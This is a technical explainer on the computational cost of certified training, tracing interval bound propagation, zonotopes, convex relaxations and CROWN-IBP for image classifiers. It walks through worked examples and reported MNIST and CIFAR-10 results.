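# The computational cost of enclosing neuron activations during neural network training

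## Enclosing neuron outputs and why training makes it costly

An enclosure of a neuron's output is a set that contains every value the neuron can produce while the network's input varies within stated limits. It may also contain values that the neuron never reaches. Enclosures are used mainly to check finished networks. If an enclosure of the final outputs contains only correct answers, no input within the limits can cause an error. Since 2017, some researchers have also computed enclosures during training, at every step and for every image, so that the finished network is easier to check. The computation then runs millions of times instead of once per test input.

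Researchers enclose neuron outputs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice.

### The worst case in a small ball

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector h, computes the affine map Wh + b from a weight matrix W and a bias vector b, and applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. Common activation functions are the ReLU, which is max(0, x), and two s-shaped curves, the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic sigmoid. In a classifier, the last layer has one output per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest output.

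The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs that differ from x by at most ε in each coordinate, where ε is the perturbation radius. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so a radius of 0.1 lets the brightness of each pixel change independently by up to 0.1.

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss L small at the training inputs themselves. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a maximum inside that objective:

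minimize over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x′, y) for x′ in the ε-ball around x.

The inner maximum is hard to compute. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding which outputs a ReLU network can reach is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every network. Their proof turns 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause needs at least one of three conditions to hold. With the conditions coded as 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) equals 1 if at least one holds and 0 if none does, and a single ReLU computes it. The network adds up these values for n clauses, so it outputs n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A fast way to decide what the network can output would therefore also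 solve 3-SAT quickly.

In the worst case, a verifier must examine every combination of active ReLUs, which pass their input on, and inactive ReLUs, which output zero. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their solver still proved several properties of these networks because it could disregard many of the ReLUs. However, *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) cites runs of up to 34 hours for verifying MNIST networks with algorithms that split the problem into cases. Runs that long are tolerable for a single verification but impractical at every training step.

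Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A fast method that stays within a fixed factor of the true maximum on every network is therefore unlikely to exist.

Mądry and colleagues replaced the maximum with a search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts somewhere in the ball and repeats the update

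xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) ).

Here ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is a step size, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. The network then trains on the point where the search ends. That point is in the ball, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss and may be lower. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of five images and found the final losses tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that PGD usually comes close to the worst case, at least compared with other attacks that follow gradients. They conceded that isolated points with a much larger loss might still exist.

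TRADES, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2019, leaves the same gap open. It adds to the ordinary loss at x a weighted penalty for the largest change in output that any x′ in the ball can cause, and it too estimates that change with an attack. In experiments by Koller and colleagues, networks trained with TRADES on MNIST kept 98.4 percent accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.1, but a fast enclosure check could certify none of the test images. The enclosures had grown too large to prove robustness, and a failed proof does not show that the networks were fragile.

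### Bounding from above

An enclosure approaches the same maximum from the other side. Take the worst output anywhere in the enclosure and compute its loss. Every reachable output lies in the enclosure, so the true worst case cannot be larger. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, sets out both inequalities, which together read:

loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss at the worst point of the enclosure.

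Certified training trains the network on the right-hand side, or on an approximation of the worst case that uses it, so that a proof of robustness is possible afterwards. The right-hand inequality depends on the enclosure being sound, meaning that it contains every reachable value. Recording the network's outputs for many sampled inputs does not give a sound enclosure, because a finite sample can miss outliers, as *Formal Verification of Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Environments* (Ladner, 2024) points out.

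The simplest sound enclosure is an interval [l, u], which in n dimensions is a box containing all vectors x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ in every coordinate. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes this box through the network layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of the center μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. An affine map sends the center to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function needs to be applied only to l and u. IBP therefore takes two matrix-vector products per layer, while an ordinary evaluation takes one, and De Palma ranks it as the verifier of its kind that requires the least computation.

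The cheapness has a price, and a network with two inputs is enough to show it. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = h₁ + h₂.

Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both h₁ and h₂, and hence [−4, 4] for y. But y equals 2x₁, which stays within [−2, 2]. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to equal 2, which is impossible because h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the looseness of interval bounds to such ignored dependencies and notes that it grows as the bounds pass through more layers. If the sum-and-difference map in this example is applied ten times in a row, the intervals reach a radius of 1,024, whereas the true radius is 32.

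### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that keeps track of these dependencies. It has a center c in n dimensions and a matrix G with n rows and q columns, and it consists of the points

Z = { c + Gβ : every coefficient β₁, …, β_q lies in [−1, 1] }.

Each column of G is a generator, a direction in which the set extends. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes such a set as the projection of a higher-dimensional cube. The q coefficients range over the cube, and G maps it into n dimensions. Ladner builds an example in the plane, centered at (1, 1). With only the generator (1, 1), the set is a line segment. Adding (1, −1) widens the segment into a square standing on its corner, and adding (1, 0) stretches the square sideways into a hexagon.

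The ε-ball is also a zonotope, with center x and generator matrix εI, where I is the identity matrix. Each input coordinate has its own generator, so the zonotope for an MNIST image starts with 784.

An affine map turns a zonotope into another zonotope, with no surplus at all:

W(c + Gβ) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)β.

The new center is Wc + b, the new generator matrix is WG, and the coefficients β are unchanged. All neurons in a layer share these coefficients, so the zonotope preserves the dependencies between them. The bounds for a single neuron come from the interval hull, the smallest box around the zonotope. In coordinate i, it runs from cᵢ − Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ| to cᵢ + Σⱼ|Gᵢⱼ|.

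In the two-input example, the inputs have center 0 and generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). After the first map, the row of G for h₁ is (1, 1) and the row for h₂ is (1, −1). Adding the rows cancels the second coefficient and gives (2, 0) for y, so the hull is [−2, 2], which is exact.

Activation functions break this exactness. Consider two neurons whose inputs are always β and −β, so that together they trace a straight segment. After a ReLU the pair is (β, 0) when β is positive and (0, −β) when it is negative. The segment has become an L. A zonotope is convex and symmetric about its center, so no zonotope equals an L, and the best one can do is to cover it. The procedure that does so is an image enclosure. Ladner's talk divides it into six steps, which the neuron h₁ from the example, now followed by a ReLU, can illustrate:

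1. Project the zonotope onto a single neuron. For h₁ this leaves β₁ + β₂.
2. Bound the neuron's input with the interval hull, here [−2, 2].
3. Fit a line to the activation function on that interval. Koller and colleagues take the slope between the two endpoints of the curve, which is 1/2 here, and let the line run through the origin.
4. Bound the approximation error, the smallest and largest difference between the function and the line. ReLU(x) − x/2 is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at both ends, so the error lies in [0, 1].
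5. Map the set through the line, which gives β₁/2 + β₂/2.
6. Add the error interval. It shifts the center by 1/2 and contributes a new generator with its own coefficient: 1/2 + β₁/2 + β₂/2 + β₃/2.

The result ranges over [−1, 2], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. If we enclose h₂ the same way, with a fourth coefficient β₄, and add the two, the sum is 1 + β₁ + β₃/2 + β₄/2, which ranges over [−1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] for the same sum, and the true range is [0, 2]. The zonotope therefore has a better upper bound but a worse lower bound. Zonotopes are exact through linear layers and often tighter overall, but after an activation function some of their bounds can be looser than those from interval arithmetic.

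### Two costs, multiplied by training

An image enclosure takes computing time in two places. One is finding the error of each neuron (step 4), which is a small problem in one variable. For a ReLU it is trivial, since only the two ends of the interval and the kink at zero need checking. A curved function such as the hyperbolic tangent needs either a formula or sampling. Once the interval is known, the number of generators does not affect the time this takes.

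The other is carrying the generators through the linear layers. An ordinary forward pass multiplies W by one vector. A zonotope requires multiplying W by the center and by every column of G, so an MNIST image with its full ε-ball takes 785 products in the first layer. The number then rises because step 6 can add one generator per neuron, or 512 for a hidden layer of 512 neurons. A faster error formula doesn't reduce the number of products, and removing generators doesn't speed up a slow search for the error.

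Training multiplies the computation for both. We can measure it in units of T, the computation needed for one standard forward and backward pass over a batch of inputs. The forward pass computes the outputs, and the backward pass computes the gradients used to update the weights. An ordinary training step takes 1 T. PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for each iteration, so an adversarial step with the eight iterations that Koller and colleagues used in training takes about 9 T.

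Their MNIST experiments allow a direct comparison of the time enclosures take in verification and in training. Verifying 10,000 test images, with one zonotope propagation each, took about 30 minutes, or 0.18 seconds per image, which is a reasonable wait for a certificate. Training a network of the same design meant 70 passes over 60,000 images, which is 4.2 million enclosures. At 0.18 seconds each, they would take almost nine days. Training also can't reuse enclosures, because every weight update changes them. They must also be differentiable, because the gradients have to pass back through the slopes and errors of every image enclosure.

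Set-based training, the method of Koller and colleagues, took far less than nine days. It propagates a zonotope forward and a set of gradients backward, and each pass over the data took 61.2 seconds, against 6.1 seconds for ordinary training. The whole run took about 10 T, or 71 minutes instead of 7. That time, measured on one small network, already includes considerable savings. The researchers processed images in batches on a graphics processor, and they describe two ways of reducing the number of generators during training. Propagating the full ε-ball would multiply the arithmetic in the first layer by 785, even if parallel hardware kept the increase in running time well below that.

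## The first training methods that propagate sets, 2017 to 2018

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep ReLU networks on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. Related methods at the time could do this only for networks with two layers. Wong and Kolter enclosed the reachable outputs in a convex polytope, a set with flat faces and no dents, and trained on its worst point. They estimated that this took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Over the next year, two groups tried to reduce this, one by estimating parts of the bound with random numbers and the other by choosing simpler sets.

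### A triangle around each ReLU

Suppose the input h of a neuron lies between l and u. If both bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is linear on the whole interval and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable: some allowed inputs may activate it and others may not. Wong and Kolter replaced the bent graph of an unstable ReLU with the smallest convex set that contains it. With z as the output, three inequalities describe this set, which is a triangle:

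z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

For the neuron h₁ = x₁ + x₂ from the earlier example, with inputs in [−2, 2], the triangle has corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2) and an area of 2. The zonotope encloses the same graph in a parallelogram of area 4, part of which lies below zero.

Once triangles have replaced all the ReLUs, finding the worst output is a linear program: the objective and all the constraints are linear. The objective is the margin, which is the output for the true class minus the output for a rival class. If the smallest margin is positive for every rival, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. However, the program has a variable for every neuron, and training would have to solve one program for each rival class of each image at every step.

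Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by turning to the dual program. This is a maximization problem in which every feasible solution, good or bad, gives a lower bound on the smallest margin. Settling for a poor solution makes the bound looser but never unsound. They showed that a single backward pass through the network, much like the one that computes gradients, produces a feasible solution. The pass starts at the output with −1 for the true class and +1 for the rival. At each layer it multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, and at each ReLU it multiplies by 0 if the neuron is inactive, by 1 if it is active and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. The bound on the margin is then

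J = a(x) − ε‖v₁‖₁ + Σⱼ lⱼ max(0, vⱼ).

Here a(x) collects the terms that depend on the unperturbed image and the biases, v₁ is the vector that arrives at the input, and ‖v₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The last term sums over the unstable neurons, and vⱼ is the value that the pass leaves at neuron j. The middle term is the most that the perturbation can change the output of a linear network. The last term accounts for the error introduced by approximating the ReLUs, and it is never positive because every lⱼ in it is negative.

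We apply the formula to the example network, which has ReLUs after h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs their sum y. For the lower bound on y, the pass starts with −1. Each ReLU halves this to −1/2, and the vector at the input is (−1, 0). With x = 0 and ε = 1, this gives J = −1. For the upper bound, we bound −y from below, starting with +1. The vector at the input is now (1, 0), and each ReLU subtracts another 2 × 1/2, so J = −3 and y is at most 3. The result is [−1, 3], the same interval as with the zonotope.

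At an unstable ReLU, the dual program allows any slope between 0 and 1 for negative values, which corresponds to choosing a line below the ReLU. Wong and Kolter fixed this slope at u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. The bound therefore in effect uses two parallel lines, as a zonotope does, which explains the agreement. A slope of 0 would have given the exact lower bound of 0 in our example, but the fixed slope has the computational advantage of making the whole backward pass linear.

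During training, the loss function takes the bounds for all rival classes instead of the network's outputs. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the result is at least as large as the worst-case loss.

### Bounds for every hidden unit

The computation so far takes only one backward pass per rival class, but it requires the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. Interval arithmetic can provide them with little computation, and Wong and Kolter tested it on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs. At a radius of 0.05, the first output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The layer-by-layer intervals put it between −11.68 and 13.47, a range more than 600 times as wide, and they called such bounds "essentially vacuous". Because the weights were random, the test is weak evidence about networks trained to keep their intervals small.

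They chose to treat each hidden neuron as if it were an output and to compute J for it in both directions. Working from the first layer to the last, the algorithm uses the bounds of earlier layers to build the triangles that it needs for the next. To do so, it must send two groups of vectors forward through the network:

- one for each input coordinate, because ‖v₁‖₁ is a sum of absolute values and every entry has to be known separately, which makes 784 vectors for an MNIST image;
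- one for each unstable neuron, starting at that neuron's layer, because each contributes its own term to the last sum in J.

This is the same workload as propagating a zonotope. The vectors for the input coordinates correspond to the generators of the ε-ball, and each unstable ReLU adds one more. In the worst case, all hidden units are unstable and the work grows quadratically with their number, because each additional unit adds a vector and also adds work for the existing vectors. A training step must also store the intermediate results to compute gradients, so memory grows in the same way.

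Training on the bound reduces some of this computation. Unstable neurons loosen J, so minimizing the loss tends to reduce their number, which leaves fewer vectors to propagate. In the MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained, few neurons in any hidden layer were unstable, and hardly any were in the third. Training does not, however, reduce the 784 vectors needed for the input coordinates.

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer, and one fully connected hidden layer. At a radius of 0.1, it reached a verified accuracy of 94.2 percent, the share of test images that it classified correctly with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the class. PGD lowered its accuracy to 95.9 percent. The true worst-case accuracy lies between these two numbers, so the enclosure underestimated it by at most 1.7 percentage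 points. The same network after ordinary training fell to 18.3 percent under PGD, and the method could verify none of its test images. Training for the guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy on digits only slightly, from 98.9 to 98.2 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images of the same size, it reduced ordinary accuracy much more, from 90.6 to 78.3 percent, and verified accuracy was 65.5 percent.

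Training on MNIST took about five hours for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) on one graphics processor, or three minutes per epoch. Wong and Kolter considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input coordinates, and each would need its own vector. They listed random projections as a possible remedy.

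### Estimating the norms with random vectors

Wong, Metzen and colleagues carried out that idea in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). The bound depends only on the sum ‖v₁‖₁. The 2017 algorithm computes every entry of v₁ and adds up the absolute values, whereas the 2018 method estimates the sum without computing the entries.

It relies on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If R₁, …, Rₙ are independent standard Cauchy variables, the weighted sum v₁R₁ + … + vₙRₙ is again Cauchy distributed, and its scale is |v₁| + … + |vₙ|. For the vector (3, −4), the combination 3R₁ − 4R₂ behaves like a single Cauchy variable multiplied by 7. (With normally distributed variables the factor would be 5, the Euclidean length.) The absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has median 1. So one can draw k such random combinations and take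 the median of their absolute values:

‖v‖₁ ≈ median( |vᵀR| ), where R is an n × k matrix of independent Cauchy numbers.

Because the fixed slopes make the pass linear, vᵀR doesn't require v. The algorithm sends the k columns of R through the network, and these replace the 784 vectors of an MNIST image. A small rearrangement handles the unstable neurons. Since max(0, v) = (|v| + v)/2 and every lⱼ in the sum is negative,

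Σⱼ lⱼ max(0, vⱼ) = ½ ( −Σⱼ |lⱼvⱼ| + Σⱼ lⱼvⱼ ).

Another k random vectors can estimate the sum of absolute values, which is also a norm, after scaling by the lⱼ. The plain sum needs one additional vector. With k fixed, the work grows linearly with the number of inputs and hidden units. The backward pass also needs less memory, because gradients flow only through the entries that form the medians.

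Wong and colleagues used 50 random vectors in most experiments and found 10 sufficient on MNIST. Both numbers are small for such an estimator. When the number of vectors k is large, the standard error of the median is about π/(2√k) times the true norm, or 22 percent of the norm at k = 50 and about 50 percent at k = 10.

The training bound is therefore no longer sound. Each estimate is about as likely to fall below the true norm as above it, and the MNIST network needs 6,572 estimates for a single certificate, so some intervals will almost certainly be too narrow. The triangles built on those intervals can then miss values that the neuron reaches. Only the norm estimates are random. The method does not sample the activation function, and the formula determines the triangle once l and u are fixed.

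Training can tolerate noise in its objective because the loss only has to push the weights in a useful direction. Certification happens afterward with the exact bound, which is sound and is easier to compute at that stage because there are no gradients to store. Wong and colleagues report verified accuracies only for the finished networks.

They also proposed a fallback for networks too large for the exact bound. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, for which error probabilities are known, and gives a certificate that holds with high probability. For 99 percent confidence on the MNIST network, their example takes the maximum of ten estimates with 200 random vectors each. Those 2,000 random vectors would replace only 784 exact ones, so the fallback would save computation only for much larger inputs.

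The noise lowered verified accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, the small MNIST network reached 95.5 percent with exact bounds and 95.0 percent with 50 random vectors. Both figures are above the 2017 result of 94.2 percent for the same architecture, so the improvement since 2017 must have come from other changes to the training, such as a different schedule for raising the radius and lowering the learning rate.

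The random projections made it possible to train larger networks. On a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, whereas the projection-based estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second. For the small MNIST network, an epoch with 10 random vectors took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes of memory. With 50 vectors, it took 74 seconds. A residual network, in which some connections skip layers, had 17 times as many hidden units and took 2,174 seconds per epoch, or 29 times as long. If the time had grown with the square of the number of hidden units, it would have taken about 295 times as long.

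Larger networks now fit into the training loop, but they were not always better. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, show how uneven the return was:

| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Verified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Verified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 47.3% | 20.8% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 53.4% | 16.6% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 53.9% | 21.8% |

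At the smaller radius, the large network took almost ten times as long as the small one and scored six points higher. The residual network took more than three times as long as the large one and added half a point. At the larger radius, the large network did worse than the small one, and the residual network used 35 times the computation of the small one to gain one point. Still, the best verified accuracy anyone had reported for the smaller radius was 20 percent.

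Wong and colleagues attributed the small benefit of larger networks to the bound. Its term ε‖v₁‖₁ acts as a penalty on the weights that grows with the radius. Many filters in the trained networks had become zero, so the additional capacity went unused. To work around this, they trained a cascade, a series of networks in which each one trains only on the images that its predecessors could not certify. This raised verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius from 53.9 to 63.6 percent, but it required training several networks and lowered ordinary accuracy.

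### Boxes, zonotopes and a hybrid of the two

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, applied a technique from program analysis to the same problem. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. An analyst chooses a family of sets, called an abstract domain, and a sound rule for each operation. In a neural network, the operations are affine maps and activation functions. Mirman and colleagues' method, known as DiffAI, makes the rules differentiable so that training can minimize a loss computed from the enclosure.

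This made it possible to change the type of set while keeping the rest of the training the same. The box domain, which is equivalent to interval bound propagation, requires the least computation. Zonotopes are another option, but *PaRoT* (2020), a later framework for this kind of training, notes that they can require more computation than boxes.

The hybrid zonotope combines them. It has a center c, a generator matrix G with m columns and a vector r of nonnegative radii, one for each neuron:

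H = { c + Gβ + r ⊙ γ : all entries of β and γ lie in [−1, 1] }.

The symbol ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication. The neurons share β, as in an ordinary zonotope, but each entry of γ belongs to only one neuron, so the r term adds a box. An affine map transforms c and G as in a zonotope and r as in a box.

The hybrid saves computation at the activation functions. An ordinary zonotope adds a new generator for each approximation error, whereas the hybrid adds the error to that neuron's existing entry in r, so m stays the same in every layer. Set-based training later adopted the same technique.

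For an MNIST image with one generator per pixel and hidden layers of 512 neurons, the number of matrix-vector products per affine map works out as follows:

| Domain | First map | Second map | Third map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hybrid zonotope, m = 784 | 785 | 786 | 786 |
| Zonotope | 785 | up to 1,297 | up to 1,809 |

The hybrid stops the number of generators from growing with depth but does not reduce the initial number. Moving some of the input's extent from G into r does. *PaRoT* calls this step decorrelation and the reverse step correlation. With no generators (m = 0), the hybrid zonotope is a box, as *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), a follow-up to DiffAI, notes. The number of generators therefore determines the amount of computation, which ranges from that of a box to close to that of a zonotope, but without the increase with depth.

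The hybrid preserves dependencies between inputs through every layer of the network, but it loses those between approximation errors after a single ReLU. In the running example, the two ReLUs have outputs a₁ and a₂. Suppose the next layer computes a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, and the layer after that adds these two values. The result is 2a₁, which ranges over [0, 4]. With the image enclosure from before, the error of a₂ cancels in the ordinary zonotope, which gives [−2, 4]. The hybrid keeps the generators of the inputs but stores both errors as radii, which can only add up, so it gives [−3, 5]. A box gives [−2, 6]. The hybrid's interval is therefore as wide as the box's, and its lower bound is the loosest of the three.

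DiffAI uses the set only to bound the worst-case loss. Training then continues with a single gradient, as it would for a single input. Koller and colleagues later objected that this discards much of the information in the zonotope.

### What a training loop could afford by the end of 2018

Full zonotopes were still used mostly to verify trained networks. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a verifier for such networks that handles the hyperbolic tangent and the sigmoid as well as the ReLU. Methods that used the tighter enclosures during training simplified them, either by estimating norms randomly instead of computing them exactly or by using radii instead of new generators.

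Researchers disagreed about using boxes. Wong and Kolter had dismissed layer-by-layer intervals for deep networks, and in 2018 Wong and colleagues described random projections as the fastest and most scalable approach they knew of. Mirman and colleagues trained with boxes that same year. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) credit them with showing that boxes scaled to much larger networks than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, which takes more computation than linear programming.

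Zhang, Chen and colleagues also measured how much time and memory the projections still required. On a small MNIST network, training with 50 random vectors was 8 times slower than training with their own CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with a linear relaxation, and used 4 times as much memory. They may have been biased toward their own method, but the gap is large, and they report that it widens for larger networks. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) likewise found most certified training methods hard to scale to larger networks, and they went back to plain intervals.

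## Interval and linear bounds as cheaper alternatives, 2018 to 2021

Wong and Kolter had dismissed interval bounds after trying them on a network with random weights. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that when networks are trained to make those bounds small, the weights adapt until the intervals are fairly tight. On a small network, a pass over the data took little more than twice as long as in ordinary training. Researchers spent much of the next three years trying to fix the weaknesses of intervals without losing that speed.

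### Two vectors per layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box through the network. Affine maps turn the box's center μ into Wμ + b and its radius r into |W|r, and activation functions act on its lower and upper bounds. The bounds are loose because multiplying by |W| adds up the radii as if all of a neuron's inputs could take their worst-case values at once.

To train on the final box, Gowal and colleagues assemble the worst-case logits, which are the classifier's raw outputs, one per class. They use the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class, then compute the usual cross-entropy loss from these values.

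The center and radius form needs two matrix products per affine map, whereas computing the endpoints directly would need four, because positive and negative weights combine with opposite ends of the interval. One radius vector describes the whole ε-ball whether the perturbation may change 784 coordinates or 150,528, while a zonotope needs a column for each. The vectors grow with the image just as they do in an ordinary forward pass, so IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes for any input size.

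Gowal and colleagues mix the worst-case loss with the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss requires a third pass because the center of the box after a ReLU is generally not what the network computes for the unperturbed image. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. IBP was therefore faster than adversarial training with seven PGD steps, which took 8.5 seconds. The method of Wong and colleagues with 50 random projections took two minutes.

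Merging the last layer with the margin, which is the true class's output minus a rival's, tightens the bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose the true class has the output a₁ + a₂ + 1 and its rival a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are ReLU outputs in [0, 2]. Bounding the classes separately puts the true class at 1 or more and the rival at 2 or less. This only guarantees a margin of at least −1, which doesn't prove that the true class wins. Subtracting the two rows of the last weight matrix first gives a margin of 2a₂ + 1, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues use this method and report a small but consistent gain.

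### Letting the network tighten its own bounds

At the start of training, the intervals are far too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues started with a radius of ε = 0, where the box is a single point and the loss is the ordinary one, and slowly raised ε to its target. They found this gradual increase necessary. Over the same period, they lowered the weight of the ordinary loss from 1 to 1/2. They also often trained with a larger ε than they used for testing, which improved generalization.

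"On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models" (2018) tested how tight the intervals had become by checking the trained networks with an exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image, and using a linear program when the solver ran out of time. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, interval bound propagation (IBP) gave a verified accuracy of 91.8 percent and the solver gave 92.0 percent. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, where IBP gave 44.1 percent and the solver 50.0 percent. Intervals can therefore be nearly as good as an exact method, but only on networks trained to keep them tight.

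The best earlier result on MNIST at 0.3 was 80.7 percent. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reported 32.0 percent, compared with 21.8 percent for Wong and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CROWN-IBP, learned from Gowal and colleagues that the 32.0 percent result had required an additional adversarial loss, and that the network reached 27.1 percent without it. At the smaller radius of 2/255, the random projections still gave the better network, with 53.9 percent compared with 50.0 percent.

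The speed also allowed a first attempt at ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, verified accuracy was 6.1 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. But ordinary accuracy fell to 16 percent, from 51 percent for the same network after ordinary training.

### One linear pass from the outputs back to the image

Zhang and colleagues found that training on interval bounds alone often diverged. Even with the ordinary loss mixed in, results varied a lot between architectures. In one comparison of eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, the median verified accuracy after IBP training was 24 percent, but one network reached only 2 percent. They attributed these problems to loose bounds early in training, which give the optimizer little useful information.

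CROWN-IBP tightens only the final bound. It first runs IBP forward to obtain l and u for every hidden neuron, the option Wong and Kolter had rejected, and then computes the margins with CROWN. CROWN, a verifier from 2018, bounds each activation function between two lines. Its backward pass works like Wong and Kolter's, except that the two lines around an unstable ReLU need not be parallel. To bound the margin from below, the pass replaces each ReLU with the lower line if its coefficient is positive and with the upper line if it is negative. When the pass reaches the image, the sign of each pixel's coefficient determines which end of that pixel's range is the worst case.

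The upper line is the upper side of Wong and Kolter's triangle. The lower line goes through the origin with a slope of 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lines. In the example network, both hidden intervals are [−2, 2], so the lower lines are 0 and the upper lines are (h + 2)/2. Adding the upper lines gives (h₁ + h₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The resulting interval, [0, 3], has the better lower bound of interval arithmetic and the better upper bound of the zonotope.

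The backward pass carries one row of coefficients per class. For L layers of n neurons and K classes, an ordinary forward pass takes on the order of Ln² operations and the backward pass KLn². Full CROWN also treats every hidden neuron as an output, so it takes about Ln + K times as many operations as a forward pass. With four layers of 512 neurons and ten classes, that is roughly 2,000 times as many, compared with 10 times for the single backward pass. Starting from the small output layer also suits convolutional networks, because graphics processors can quickly pass a few rows backward through a convolution but have no fast operation for multiplying two convolutions together.

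In theory, then, CROWN-IBP can take up to K times as long as IBP, or strictly K − 1 times, since the true class has no margin against itself. In practice, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.5 to 3.5 times. Part of the difference comes from their schedule. They compute the linear bound only while ε is rising and in most settings shift its weight gradually to the interval bound, so the last phase is pure IBP. The linear bound also keeps the graphics processor busier. Their total training times, in seconds, include the convex outer polytope method with 50 random projections:

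| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Convex outer polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two small convolutional layers | 245 | 371 | 1,708 |
| MNIST, four convolutional layers | 364 | 954 | 35,518 |
| MNIST, three wide convolutional layers | 1,032 | 3,649 | 160,794 |
| CIFAR-10, two small convolutional layers | 734 | 1,148 | 2,372 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 1,407 | 4,137 | 51,145 |
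| CIFAR-10, five convolutional layers, four processors | 40,496 | 91,288 | – |

On the third MNIST network, the polytope method took almost 45 hours, CROWN-IBP about one hour and IBP 17 minutes. The ratio of the polytope method's time to IBP's ranges from 3 on the smallest CIFAR-10 network to 156 on this one, so a single slowdown factor for the older method means little unless the architecture is specified.

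Training with the linear bound took longer than IBP but produced better networks in most settings. In Zhang and colleagues' own runs on their largest network, the best verified accuracy rose from 91.5 to 93.0 percent on MNIST at 0.3, and from 29.2 to 33.1 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, where they kept the linear bound to the end of training, it rose from 44.8 to 54.0 percent. This matched the result of Wong and colleagues' random projections, which had outperformed IBP only in that setting.

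### Removing the number of classes

A factor of ten is manageable on CIFAR-10, but a backward pass with one row per class becomes too large on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) removed this factor with a technique called loss fusion, which works because training requires only the loss, a single number, and not the individual margins.

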